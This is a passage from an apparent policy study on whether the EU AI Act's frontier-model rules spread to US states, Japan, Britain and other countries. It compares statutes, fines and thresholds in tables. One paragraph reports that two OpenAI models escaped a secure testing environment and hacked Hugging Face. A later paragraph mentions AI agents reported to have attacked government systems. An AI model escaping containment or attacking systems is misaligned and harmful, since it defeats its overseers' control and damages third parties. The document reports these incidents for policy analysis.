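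The September amendments removed the audit duty and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and let developers send their assessments of internal use to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. One change broadened the bill by counting a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, down from more than 100 in the July version.

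Anthropic supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. They objected to the bill's test based on company size, pointing out that a small firm can build a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues had given a similar warning, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The EU's model rules have no revenue test, so on this point the business groups were closer to the EU's approach than the legislators were. The Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

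### What SB 53 took from Brussels

The legislative record contains one direct acknowledgement of European influence. Bennett, who prepared both committee analyses, wrote in July that the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". According to Bennett, all three were flexible about which models and developers a law should cover.

The July version of SB 53 had that flexibility, because it would have let California's attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation, much as the Commission can change the EU's compute threshold. The September amendments removed this power. Instead, from 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend new definitions each year, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. Bennett repeated the acknowledgement in September, although the bill had by then lost most of that flexibility.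 The flexibility also already had a Californian precedent in the powers of the board proposed in SB 1047.

Bennett also knew the European compute threshold. The July analysis notes that California's threshold is ten times higher and matches SB 1047's, so legislators had the EU's figure when they kept their own.

Bommasani and colleagues used the EU as one source among many. They cited the AI Act's alternative criteria for identifying risky models, its scientific panel and its whistleblower provisions. They wanted California to align its standards with other jurisdictions' to spare developers extra work, but also hoped the state would provide a "blueprint" for others. Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2022 forecast, was one of the draft's reviewers.

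The bill's supporters credited Californians. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, described the July amendments as putting the working group's recommendations into law. In its press release, Senator Scott Wiener's office mentioned the EU only to contrast its safety plans, which companies submit privately to a government agency, with California's, which are less detailed but public. These statements prove little on their own, but the office also named another source for the safety frameworks, the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. The EU's Code drew on the same company policies, so the two texts would look alike even if neither had influenced the other.

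The origin of SB 53's incident-reporting rule is harder to trace. Its 15-day deadline matches the EU's for most serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and the September analysis gives no source for it. But Bommasani and colleagues had modelled their incident-reporting proposal on American reporting systems for aircraft, vaccines and cyberattacks.

| SB 53 provision | Nearest EU rule | Verdict |
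|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Threshold of 10^25 operations | Parallel |
| Published safety framework | Article 55 and the Code's safety chapter | Parallel |
| Incident reports within 15 days | Incident reports under Article 55 | Undetermined |
| Yearly advice on the law's definitions | The Commission's power to change the threshold | Undetermined |
| No copyright policy or training summary | Article 53 | Rejected |

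### OpenAI's attempts to import the Code of Practice

California also had the chance to give the EU's Code of Practice legal force. OpenAI proposed this to Newsom on 11 August 2025 in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter from its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2025). Under the proposal, California would treat a developer as complying with its requirements if the developer signed the Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane argued that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering.

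SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services recognise equivalent federal rules, but it makes no such provision for foreign ones. California therefore did not accept compliance with the EU's rules as a substitute for compliance with its own.

The idea returned the next year in an Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444. It would have protected developers from liability if a frontier model caused a disaster, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. To qualify, a developer had to have published a safety protocol and a report on the model, and could not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the article that provides for the Code.

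OpenAI supported SB 3444, while Anthropic backed a rival bill that would have required plans for public safety and child protection, according to Fortune (2026). Experts told the magazine that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass because it required so little of developers. On 22 May 2026 the Illinois Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the General Assembly's *SB3444* page.

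These two episodes are the clearest American examples of a company lobbying for an EU rule. OpenAI wanted its European commitments to count at home, which would have saved it from meeting two sets of requirements and, in Illinois, helped protect it from lawsuits. Bradford's theory predicts that companies lobby to impose such rules on local rivals, but OpenAI was not trying to do that.

### New York and Illinois follow California

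New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California had added safety duties to SB 53, so the original RAISE Act was not a copy of SB 53. Both bills required safety frameworks and incident reports and defined the dangers in similar ways, but New York's fines were much higher, at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

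Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after the legislature had agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill placed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", and explains that the amendments met her concerns by aligning it with SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they adopted the same $500 million revenue test and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

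Illinois lawmakers copied wording from California's SB 53. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill's May version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as California does, and also lists "theft by false pretense" among the crimes a model might commit. It requires a safety framework covering the same ten topics in the same order. Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *HB4799*, borrowed even more openly, taking SB 53's formal title and proposing a public computing cluster called ILCompute.

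Illinois also went further than California. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. In the May version, auditors can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois is stricter than the EU on audits. It may not have taken the idea from California's abandoned clause, because Bommasani and colleagues had already listed Illinois and New York in June 2025 as states considering annual audits.

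The table compares the three laws. The Illinois deadline and fines are those in the May version.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Revenue test for large developers | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
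| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### A California effect

Other American states used California's law as their template, not the EU's. New York's governor set out to align with California, and Illinois legislators reused the California law's text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three states' laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois's SB 315 as modelled in significant part on the other two. This evidence of California's influence is much stronger than any evidence linking SB 53 to the EU's rules. California was not the only influence, though, since Illinois chose New York's 72-hour deadline over California's 15 days.

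Although there are only three of these states, Illinois lawmakers estimated that they account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. A developer that wants to sell across the country has little reason to prepare a separate safety framework for the other 47 states. Many of these developers are based in California, so they could not avoid SB 53 by no longer selling there.

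EU influence could have reached New York and Illinois through SB 53, but the parts they copied (the revenue test, the definition of catastrophic risk and the published framework) have no known European origin. Bennett linked only one feature of SB 53 to the EU, the flexible definition of who is covered, and it had almost disappeared before the other states looked at the law.

California influenced the EU's rules for labelling AI-generated content. The chairs of a group working on the EU's code for marking this content wrote that California's law on the subject "played an instrumental role" in defining and negotiating their own rules. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* includes their statement. Politicians like to publicise praise for their laws, but this acknowledgement is unusually specific and comes from the EU side. Although it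 concerns content labels and not frontier models, it fits Crum's expectation that the EU would learn from others as well as teach them.

SB 53 may become stricter. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report this, because the law treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, and deception only if there is a material increase in catastrophic risk. The following month OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill in 2025, asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger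 cybersecurity standards throughout development.

These changes would move SB 53 towards Article 55, which already requires adequate cybersecurity and covers risks that arise during a model's development. But the hack is enough to explain OpenAI's request, and competition may be another reason for it. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of the safeguards could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he thought the safeguards might also be necessary.

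### The federal government against state laws

While these states were writing rules for frontier developers, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's warning against "50 discordant State" standards.

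An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did not stop other states from following California. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois enacted its stricter law the following July. The order may still have encouraged states to keep their laws similar, since similar laws are harder to attack as inconsistent. But Hochul said she amended the RAISE Act because it lacked precision.

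Congress had not set duties for frontier developers by early December 2026, so the forecast that it would not copy the EU's model rules has held so far. In its dealings with California, Anthropic wrote that the federal government was the best place to regulate frontier safety, but that AI would keep advancing before there was a federal consensus. OpenAI, in its own dealings with the state, wanted agreements with federal agencies to count as compliance with state law. SB 53 and SB 315 partly allow for this, because each lets officials recognise equivalent federal rules. In the May version of the Illinois bill, those federal rules must include outside audits.

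### Early access and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the federal government moved from opposing state regulation to intervening in model releases. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

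Siegmann and Anderljung forecast that a "Washington effect" was unlikely, on the assumption that American federal rules would not be the world's strictest. That assumption came into doubt in June 2026, when the American government kept two leading models off the market for nearly three weeks. The Commission could not have done this under the AI Act's model rules, because its enforcement powers began only in August, and it is not known to have removed a model since.

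The EU's written rules are still stricter, with wider coverage and much larger fines than even the state laws. The federal framework is formally voluntary. Export controls gave the Commerce Department a powerful way to stop a release, but a developer cannot prepare for an unpredictable order as it can for a published list of duties.

The forecasters were therefore wrong to assume that the United States would be the less demanding regulator in every respect, but their conclusion has held up. No foreign law modelled on the federal framework has come to light. One reason may be that other governments have little to copy. In November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not disclose how the framework worked. The main federal idea to appear in other laws is the 10^26 threshold from President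 Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has since rescinded.

A Washington effect could still arise through companies. If a developer waits for an American review before launching each new model, and launches it everywhere on the same day, customers in Paris and Seoul will wait too. The developer could avoid this only by releasing the model abroad first, which export controls are designed to let the American government prevent.

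## Japan's promotion law and the missing UK frontier bill

Japan and the UK had more reason than California to follow the EU. Japan had already raised its privacy standards to secure free data flows with Europe, and the UK had applied EU law until the end of 2020. Yet by December 2026 neither country had imposed binding safety duties on frontier model developers. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that did not include them. The UK's Labour Party promised them before winning the 2024 election but has not published a bill.

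### What the Japanese act contains

Japan's parliament, the Diet, approved its AI law on 28 May 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls Japan the second major economy in the Asia-Pacific region to pass a comprehensive AI law, after South Korea. Most of the act took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September, according to the OECD.

The act has only 28 articles, and few of them concern companies' conduct, according to the official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). The act's stated purpose is to improve citizens' lives and develop the economy by promoting AI. It also aims to keep the ability to develop AI in Japan and make Japanese industry more competitive, partly for national security. The one paragraph on harm states that misuse of AI can assist crime, leak personal information and infringe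 copyright, and calls for transparency in how people develop and use the technology.

Much of the act organises the government's own work. It creates an AI strategy headquarters made up of the whole cabinet, with the prime minister as chair and the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy as deputies. The headquarters drafts a basic plan for promoting AI, which the cabinet approves and the prime minister publishes. Under other articles, the government is to share computing facilities and datasets with researchers and companies, train specialists and teach the public about AI.

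Article 7 sets out the responsibilities of anyone who develops or provides AI products and services, or uses AI in a business. According to Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan*, it will probably also apply to foreign firms. Companies should "endeavor" to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries. They also "must cooperate" with measures that national and local governments take under the act, whereas ordinary citizens only have to try to cooperate. But the act does not list anything that a cooperating company has to do, such as testing a model, keeping documentation or reporting an incident.

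Article 16 requires the government to follow developments in AI, analyse cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights, and consider how to respond. The government can then give companies and researchers guidance and advice. The headquarters can request documents and explanations from ministries and other public bodies and, when it considers this particularly necessary, ask anyone else to cooperate.

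The act contains no penalties. If a developer refused to share its test results, officials could argue that it had broken its duty to cooperate, but the act would not let them fine it, search its offices or stop it from selling the model. South Korea's fines are tiny by European standards, but its ministry can inspect a company and order it to correct a violation.

Japanese officials can still publicly pressure a company. In October 2025, users of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 made clips with figures resembling well-known anime characters. Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister responsible for AI strategy, said the government had asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright. A company that wants Japanese customers has reason to listen to such a request, but it can decide how far to comply.

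### Guidelines and older laws

Japan relies on guidelines and on laws that predate its AI promotion act. Article 13 of that act requires the government to issue guidelines in line with "international norms". Two ministries had already published *AI Guidelines for Business* in April 2024, asking developers of the most advanced systems to follow the Hiroshima code, a voluntary G7 code whose drafting Japan led. The guidelines partly overlap with Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, including on testing and risk management, but a developer can ignore them without breaking the law.

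The binding rules are in general laws, such as those on personal data, copyright and crime. These laws apply when someone causes a particular kind of harm and do not require a developer to look for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model.

Japan's existing copyright law differs in substance from the EU's. Since 2019 it has generally allowed anyone to copy protected works for data analysis, including AI training, unless this would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Japan has no general system for rights holders to reserve their works from such use, so it could not simply copy the Article 53 duty to have a policy for respecting those reservations.

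### Japan's decision against binding duties

Japan's government signalled a preference for strong AI regulation in early 2024, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. That February, a project team in the governing Liberal Democratic Party published the outline of a "basic law for promoting responsible AI". The government would have designated the developers of the largest models and required them to test their models, let outsiders look for weaknesses and report to the state, with penalties for failing to comply. These duties closely followed the voluntary commitments that American companies had made at the White House in 2023, so even this stricter proposal owed at least as much to the United States as to the EU.

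The government then chose a lighter approach. In February 2025, a study group it had convened recommended limiting new legal duties to problems that companies could not be expected to solve voluntarily. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* says the act aims to make Japan "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". It also presents the act as a "global model", the role that the Council of the EU had claimed for its own law a year earlier.

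When the Diet voted, the EU's AI Act had been in force for nearly ten months and Japanese officials knew it well, so Japan's decision not to impose binding duties on developers was deliberate. It is less clear whether anyone in Tokyo weighed Articles 53 and 55 individually. Their duties did not yet apply, and the Code of Practice appeared six weeks after the vote. No official explanation has come to light for why Japan left out specific requirements, such as the public summary of training content.

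Japan could still add duties for model developers. The act requires the government to review how the law is working, taking international trends into account, and to act on the results if necessary. If many other countries adopted such duties, that would be a reason for Japan to add them too. No known amendment adds them.

### Britain's promise, step by step

British policy began from a similar position. In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields and proposed no new AI law for the time being. For example, the medicines regulator would deal with AI in medicine and the financial regulator with AI in banks. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* calls this approach adaptable but warns that many regulators lack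 the money, powers and expertise for it. The approach also leaves nobody in charge of a general-purpose model that is used in every field.

The Conservatives may have been moving towards a law for such models before they lost power. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* mentions persistent rumours of a bill that would have made leading developers' voluntary promise to submit to safety assessments legally binding.

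Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Two weeks after the party won, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, committed the government only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Coulter reported for Reuters, in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, that the speech included more than 35 bills but none on AI. Taylor Wessing expected any eventual law to be less comprehensive than the EU's.

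Ministers later repeated the promise in a reply to a committee of MPs. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, they agreed that AI-specific legislation was needed and said they would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models.

In February 2025 The Guardian reported that UK ministers had postponed a short bill requiring companies to hand over large AI models for government testing. They had intended to introduce it before Christmas but put it off until at least the summer. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, into the next session of parliament, because Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted a larger bill that also dealt with copyright.

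The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, did not mention an AI bill. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* found AI spread across other reforms, including a bill that would let businesses test new products in controlled conditions. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* noted that Labour had so far avoided drawing on the EU's AI Act.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how he spread responsibility for technology across several departments. Burnham also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. Pressure for a law grew in early autumn, partly because of reports that AI agents built by American companies had attacked government systems in Australia, Canada and the United States.

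The new government's statements on AI legislation have differed. In late September, Narayan said at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). In a speech on 12 October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a law to restrain frontier AI would be counterproductive. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) describes this as a rejection of calls for compulsory independent testing.

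### The reasons for delay

Ministers and their colleagues have given different reasons at different times for not introducing the frontier AI bill. Starmer's government put economic growth first and expected AI to provide some of it. Labour sources told The Guardian in February 2025 that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies.

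Copyright then became another obstacle to the bill. In December 2024 the government had proposed letting developers train on protected works unless the owners reserved their rights, along with more transparency about training data. This was close to the EU's approach. Musicians, writers and publishers protested. Ministers tied the frontier bill to this dispute, so the safety rules had to wait for an agreement between the AI and creative industries.

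By October 2026 Narayan was citing copyright law as a reason Britain did not need the bill. He said the country had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. According to Breese, John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on their works without a licence, but that is different from a ban on training.

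The argument has a larger gap, because the models that British people use are trained abroad. When Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain. Even if Britain had a ban on training, it would not cover a dangerous model trained in California. The EU avoids this problem because its duties apply to models sold in Europe, wherever they were trained.

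Reynolds pointed out that the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China, and that "this is not something any one country could pass a law for" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). If a British law led developers to keep their models out of the country, Britain would lose tools it needs to find and repair weaknesses in its own computer systems.

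The Centre for the Governance of AI compared model releases in Europe with those in the United States and found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). Britain had no law for AI models, so such a law cannot explain its 7 percent, although Smith presents the figures as a warning about regulation. EU rules that Britain lacks could account for at most the other four percentage points, and the AI Act is only one of those rules.

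These figures don't rule out a larger loss if Britain demanded more than the EU does, such as official approval before each release. Britain is also a much smaller market than the EU, so a developer would give up less by leaving it. But the risk of developers leaving is a better argument against a special British test than against copying Article 55. Developers that sell in the EU already have to meet that article's requirements, so the same duties in Britain would add little to their costs and give them little reason to leave.

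### What the AI Security Institute can do

Ministers who defend the lack of a law usually point to the AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. Its more than 100 technical specialists test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, often before release, and check whether the safeguards work. In October 2026 they were evaluating models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to parliament (Narayan, 2026).

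The institute does this by agreement. Leading developers said at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 that they would let governments test their models before release, but no law obliges them to. By the following year, MPs were worried by reports that the institute could not get access to some models, according to Computer Weekly. In October 2026 Narayan told parliament that ministers had spent several weeks working with developers and the American government to "retain access". The American government's involvement shows how little control Britain has, because by then American officials were themselves intervening in the timing of model releases.

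The institute's findings also have no legal force. A developer could release a model even if the institute's scientists concluded that it was too dangerous. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, made this point on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised the institute's work but stressed that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access or the disclosure of incidents.

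Even the law Labour once promised might not have changed this. According to SCL, the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. That would have made the institute harder to abolish but would not necessarily have given it power over them. The short bill The Guardian described would have gone further by requiring companies to hand over their models.

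In his October speech, Narayan compared the institute with the factory inspectorate that parliament created in 1833, after earlier laws protecting child workers had failed because nobody enforced them. The comparison works better as an argument for a bill, because the four inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills and a law to enforce.

The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The EU's model rules already address several of them:

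| Gap identified by the MPs | Nearest EU rule for systemic-risk models |
|---|---|
| No legal power to get access to models | The Commission can demand access to evaluate a model |
| No safety evidence required before release | Providers must evaluate the model and assess its risks |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | The Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market |
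| No independent verification of safety claims | No routine outside audit, but the Commission can run its own evaluation |

A British law that closed these gaps would look much like Article 55 of the EU's Act, even if its drafters did not copy it. Others besides the MPs want such a law. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reports a proposal for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in December 2026 that independent evaluation should become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. She contrasted the institute's budget of £80 million a year with more than £2 trillion of annual spending on AI worldwide.

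### The cyber security bill

Britain may gain some power over developers through a different law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October 2026. The bill would protect essential services such as energy, health care and drinking water. In his written statement on 12 October, Narayan said the government was considering how to extend it to the risks of AI-enabled attacks and loss of control, for example by having organisations report near misses.

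The government tabled a new clause later that month. Smith, who opposes it, argues that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. A model's developer could fall under the law as a critical supplier if an energy company relies on the model. The website UnHerd published this argument with a picture caption that said Britain was following in the EU's regulatory footsteps.

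Even on Smith's broad reading, the clause differs from the EU's model rules. The AI Act bases a developer's duties on the model's computing power or capabilities, whereas the British clause would base them on who uses the model. A very powerful model would therefore remain outside the law if no essential service relied on it. The bill does have a link to EU law, because it amends 2018 regulations that implemented an EU directive on network security. But that directive has nothing to do with general-purpose models, so the clause is parallel to the AI Act's rules rather than copied from them.

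### Refusal in Tokyo, delay in London

Japan and the UK could both have adopted the EU's rules but did not, which counts as a rejection here. The two rejections differ in kind, and the UK's is less settled.

| EU rule | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 duties for systemic-risk models | Rejected after the government considered binding duties | Rejected so far, after a promise of binding duties |
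| Article 53 documentation and training summary | Rejected, with no known explanation | Rejected so far; proposed more openness about training data in 2024 |
| Article 53 copyright policy | Rejected; existing law broadly permits training | Rejected so far; proposed a similar opt-out in 2024 |

Britain deliberately chose not to write a general AI law modelled on the EU's Act. Conservative and Labour governments both preferred to work through existing regulators. Up to 2025, ministers kept saying that they wanted binding rules for frontier developers and kept postponing them. Labour raised the subject itself and the government built one of the world's leading testing bodies, so lack of interest is a poor explanation for the delay. Reynolds's statement in December 2026 came closer to a refusal, but it concerned Britain acting alone, and Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections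 before international talks finish.

### The case that both chose compatibility

One could argue that this reading understates the EU's influence. In 2022 Anderljung expected Britain to want AI rules that were different from the EU's but compatible with them, and on the surface that is what happened in both Britain and Japan. Japan's guidelines have to follow international norms, and Britain's institute tests for several of the dangers the Code of Practice covers. A developer that follows the Code could satisfy nearly everything Japan and Britain ask of it. Its Japanese and British customers would also benefit from the testing it does for the EU, so their governments could leave regulation to the EU.

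Nothing in Japan's or the UK's approach makes it harder to comply with the EU's Act. This isn't evidence of European influence, because a country with no binding duties for developers is compatible with every other country's rules. Stronger evidence would be a provision that let developers use their European paperwork to meet a domestic requirement, as OpenAI proposed in California. Neither country has such a provision, because neither has a requirement to which it could apply.

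The reasons officials gave also suggest that neither country was following the EU. Japan wanted to be friendlier to AI companies than other countries, which makes sense only if its rules are lighter than theirs. Britain delayed its bill to stay close to Washington and later refused to legislate alone for fear of losing American models. Ministers relying on the EU to regulate developers for them would have had good reason not to say so. But the British government spent the autumn of 2026 negotiating its own access to models, which it would hardly have needed to do if it trusted the AI Office to handle the risks.

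Britain now prefers to seek AI rules through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that countries must agree that humans will always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The government wants a "Manchester Compact" covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Such an agreement could bring Britain duties much like the EU's, but the United States and China would have to accept them too, and neither is likely to sign a text it regards as European law.

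## Other countries, the European AI treaty and American trade pressure

South Korea, California, Japan and Britain dominate debates about the Brussels effect, but a score based on them alone could mislead. For other countries, the main question is whether their laws place duties on the developers of general-purpose or frontier models, or only sort uses of AI into risk categories, as the EU does for hiring and policing. CEPA's 2025 count found only Canada and Brazil drafting laws like the EU's. It did not distinguish between these two kinds of law, and it is now out of date.

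### Canada's lapsed bill

The Canadian government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first version regulated "high-impact" systems, which the government would define later, and included no duties for general-purpose models.

In autumn 2023 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that would have required developers of general-purpose systems to assess and reduce the risks before release, and to describe in plain language what the system could do. Champagne said one aim of the amendments was alignment with the EU's AI Act. Korean and Japanese ministers never acknowledged such an aim for their own model rules.

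Canada's design still differed from the EU's. Chambers' *Australian government takes the next step to legislate AI in Australia* describes Canada as presuming that all general-purpose AI is high-risk, whereas the EU divides models into two tiers. A small developer could therefore have faced heavier duties in Canada than in Europe.

The bill died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and its unfinished government bills. CEPA's count still listed the bill as a work in progress. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said the government would put less weight on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. The government had not introduced a replacement by the end of 2025.

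### Brazil's bill 2338

Brazil came closer to copying the EU's rules for AI models. Its Senate approved bill 2338 on 10 December 2024, four months after the EU's AI Act entered into force. Like the Act, the bill bans some uses of AI as too risky and places duties on high-risk ones. According to CEPA, however, industry pressure had already weakened some of the high-risk provisions.

The Brazilian Senate's text also has a section on general-purpose and generative systems. Before selling access to a system that poses a "systemic risk", its developer must document the tests performed and the risks that could not be removed, and publish a summary of the training data. The EU had earlier used the same label for its top tier of models and required the same kind of summary. Both features are distinctive, so the Senate probably drew on the EU's rules, particularly as Brazilian lawmakers had already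 named the EU as the inspiration for an earlier AI bill.

The senators changed what they borrowed. The bill defines systemic risk by the effect on fundamental rights and sets no compute threshold, so developers would find it harder to know in advance whether it covers them. It would also go further than the EU on copyright by requiring developers to pay rights holders whose works they use for commercial training.

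If Brazil enacted this section, it would be the clearest case yet of a large country outside Europe copying the EU's duties for models. At the end of 2025, a special committee of the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, was still examining the bill. The Chamber can amend the bill and could easily remove the section on models without changing the rest.

### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam, unlike Canada and Brazil, has an AI law in force. The National Assembly passed it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk and puts the main burden on providers of high-risk systems, who must have them assessed against official requirements. It also promotes the industry, with a national fund for AI development and a scheme for testing new products under relaxed rules.

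Vietnam's risk categories resemble the EU's and appeared after them, so the EU is a plausible source. But they classify AI systems by the harm they could do in use, and the law has no known counterpart to the EU's systemic-risk tier. Vietnam therefore counts towards the spread of the AI Act in general but, on present evidence, not towards the spread of its rules for general-purpose models.

### Australia's changes of direction

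Australia considered duties for model developers, dropped the idea, and returned to it within three years. In early 2024 the government said it would consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses. It also saw a need to consider specific obligations for frontier or general-purpose models, according to AGORA's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*.

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk AI. It suggested applying them to every general-purpose model because it considered such models, which can be adapted to so many purposes, riskier as a class than other AI. This single set of rules was closer to Canada's single tier than to the EU's two. The government also asked the public whether general-purpose models should instead face only some of the guardrails, or additional ones. The lawyers Robinson and Dawson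 (2024) wrote that the proposal would bring Australia into line with the EU, Canada and Britain, although at the time Canada had only drafted its law and Britain had only promised one.

Australia's government dropped the guardrails in a national AI plan in December 2025, arguing that existing law was sufficient and that a new A$30 million AI Safety Institute could help with any gaps. The Otago Daily Times article *Australia full speed ahead on AI train* links this reversal to the plan's main aim of attracting international data centres. At that point Australia looked like another country that had considered and rejected European-style rules.

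Australia returned to regulation in July 2026, but at first its plans had little to do with dangerous models. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "Australian Standards for AI" that would require large data centres to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently. The law firm Lander & Rogers also expected limits on training AI with Australian copyright material. The Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* presented the standards for data centres and AI training as the first that any government would put into law.

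In September, PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper from the prime minister's department, called data centre investment essential to national security and productivity. Its proposals covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more. They also included safety conditions for companies that train large models in Australia, such as a requirement to report certain incidents to the federal government (International Business Times, *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards*, 2026). These conditions would not have covered a model trained in California and used in Sydney, a gap that also weakens the British argument about copyright.

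### The Medicare breach and the November plan

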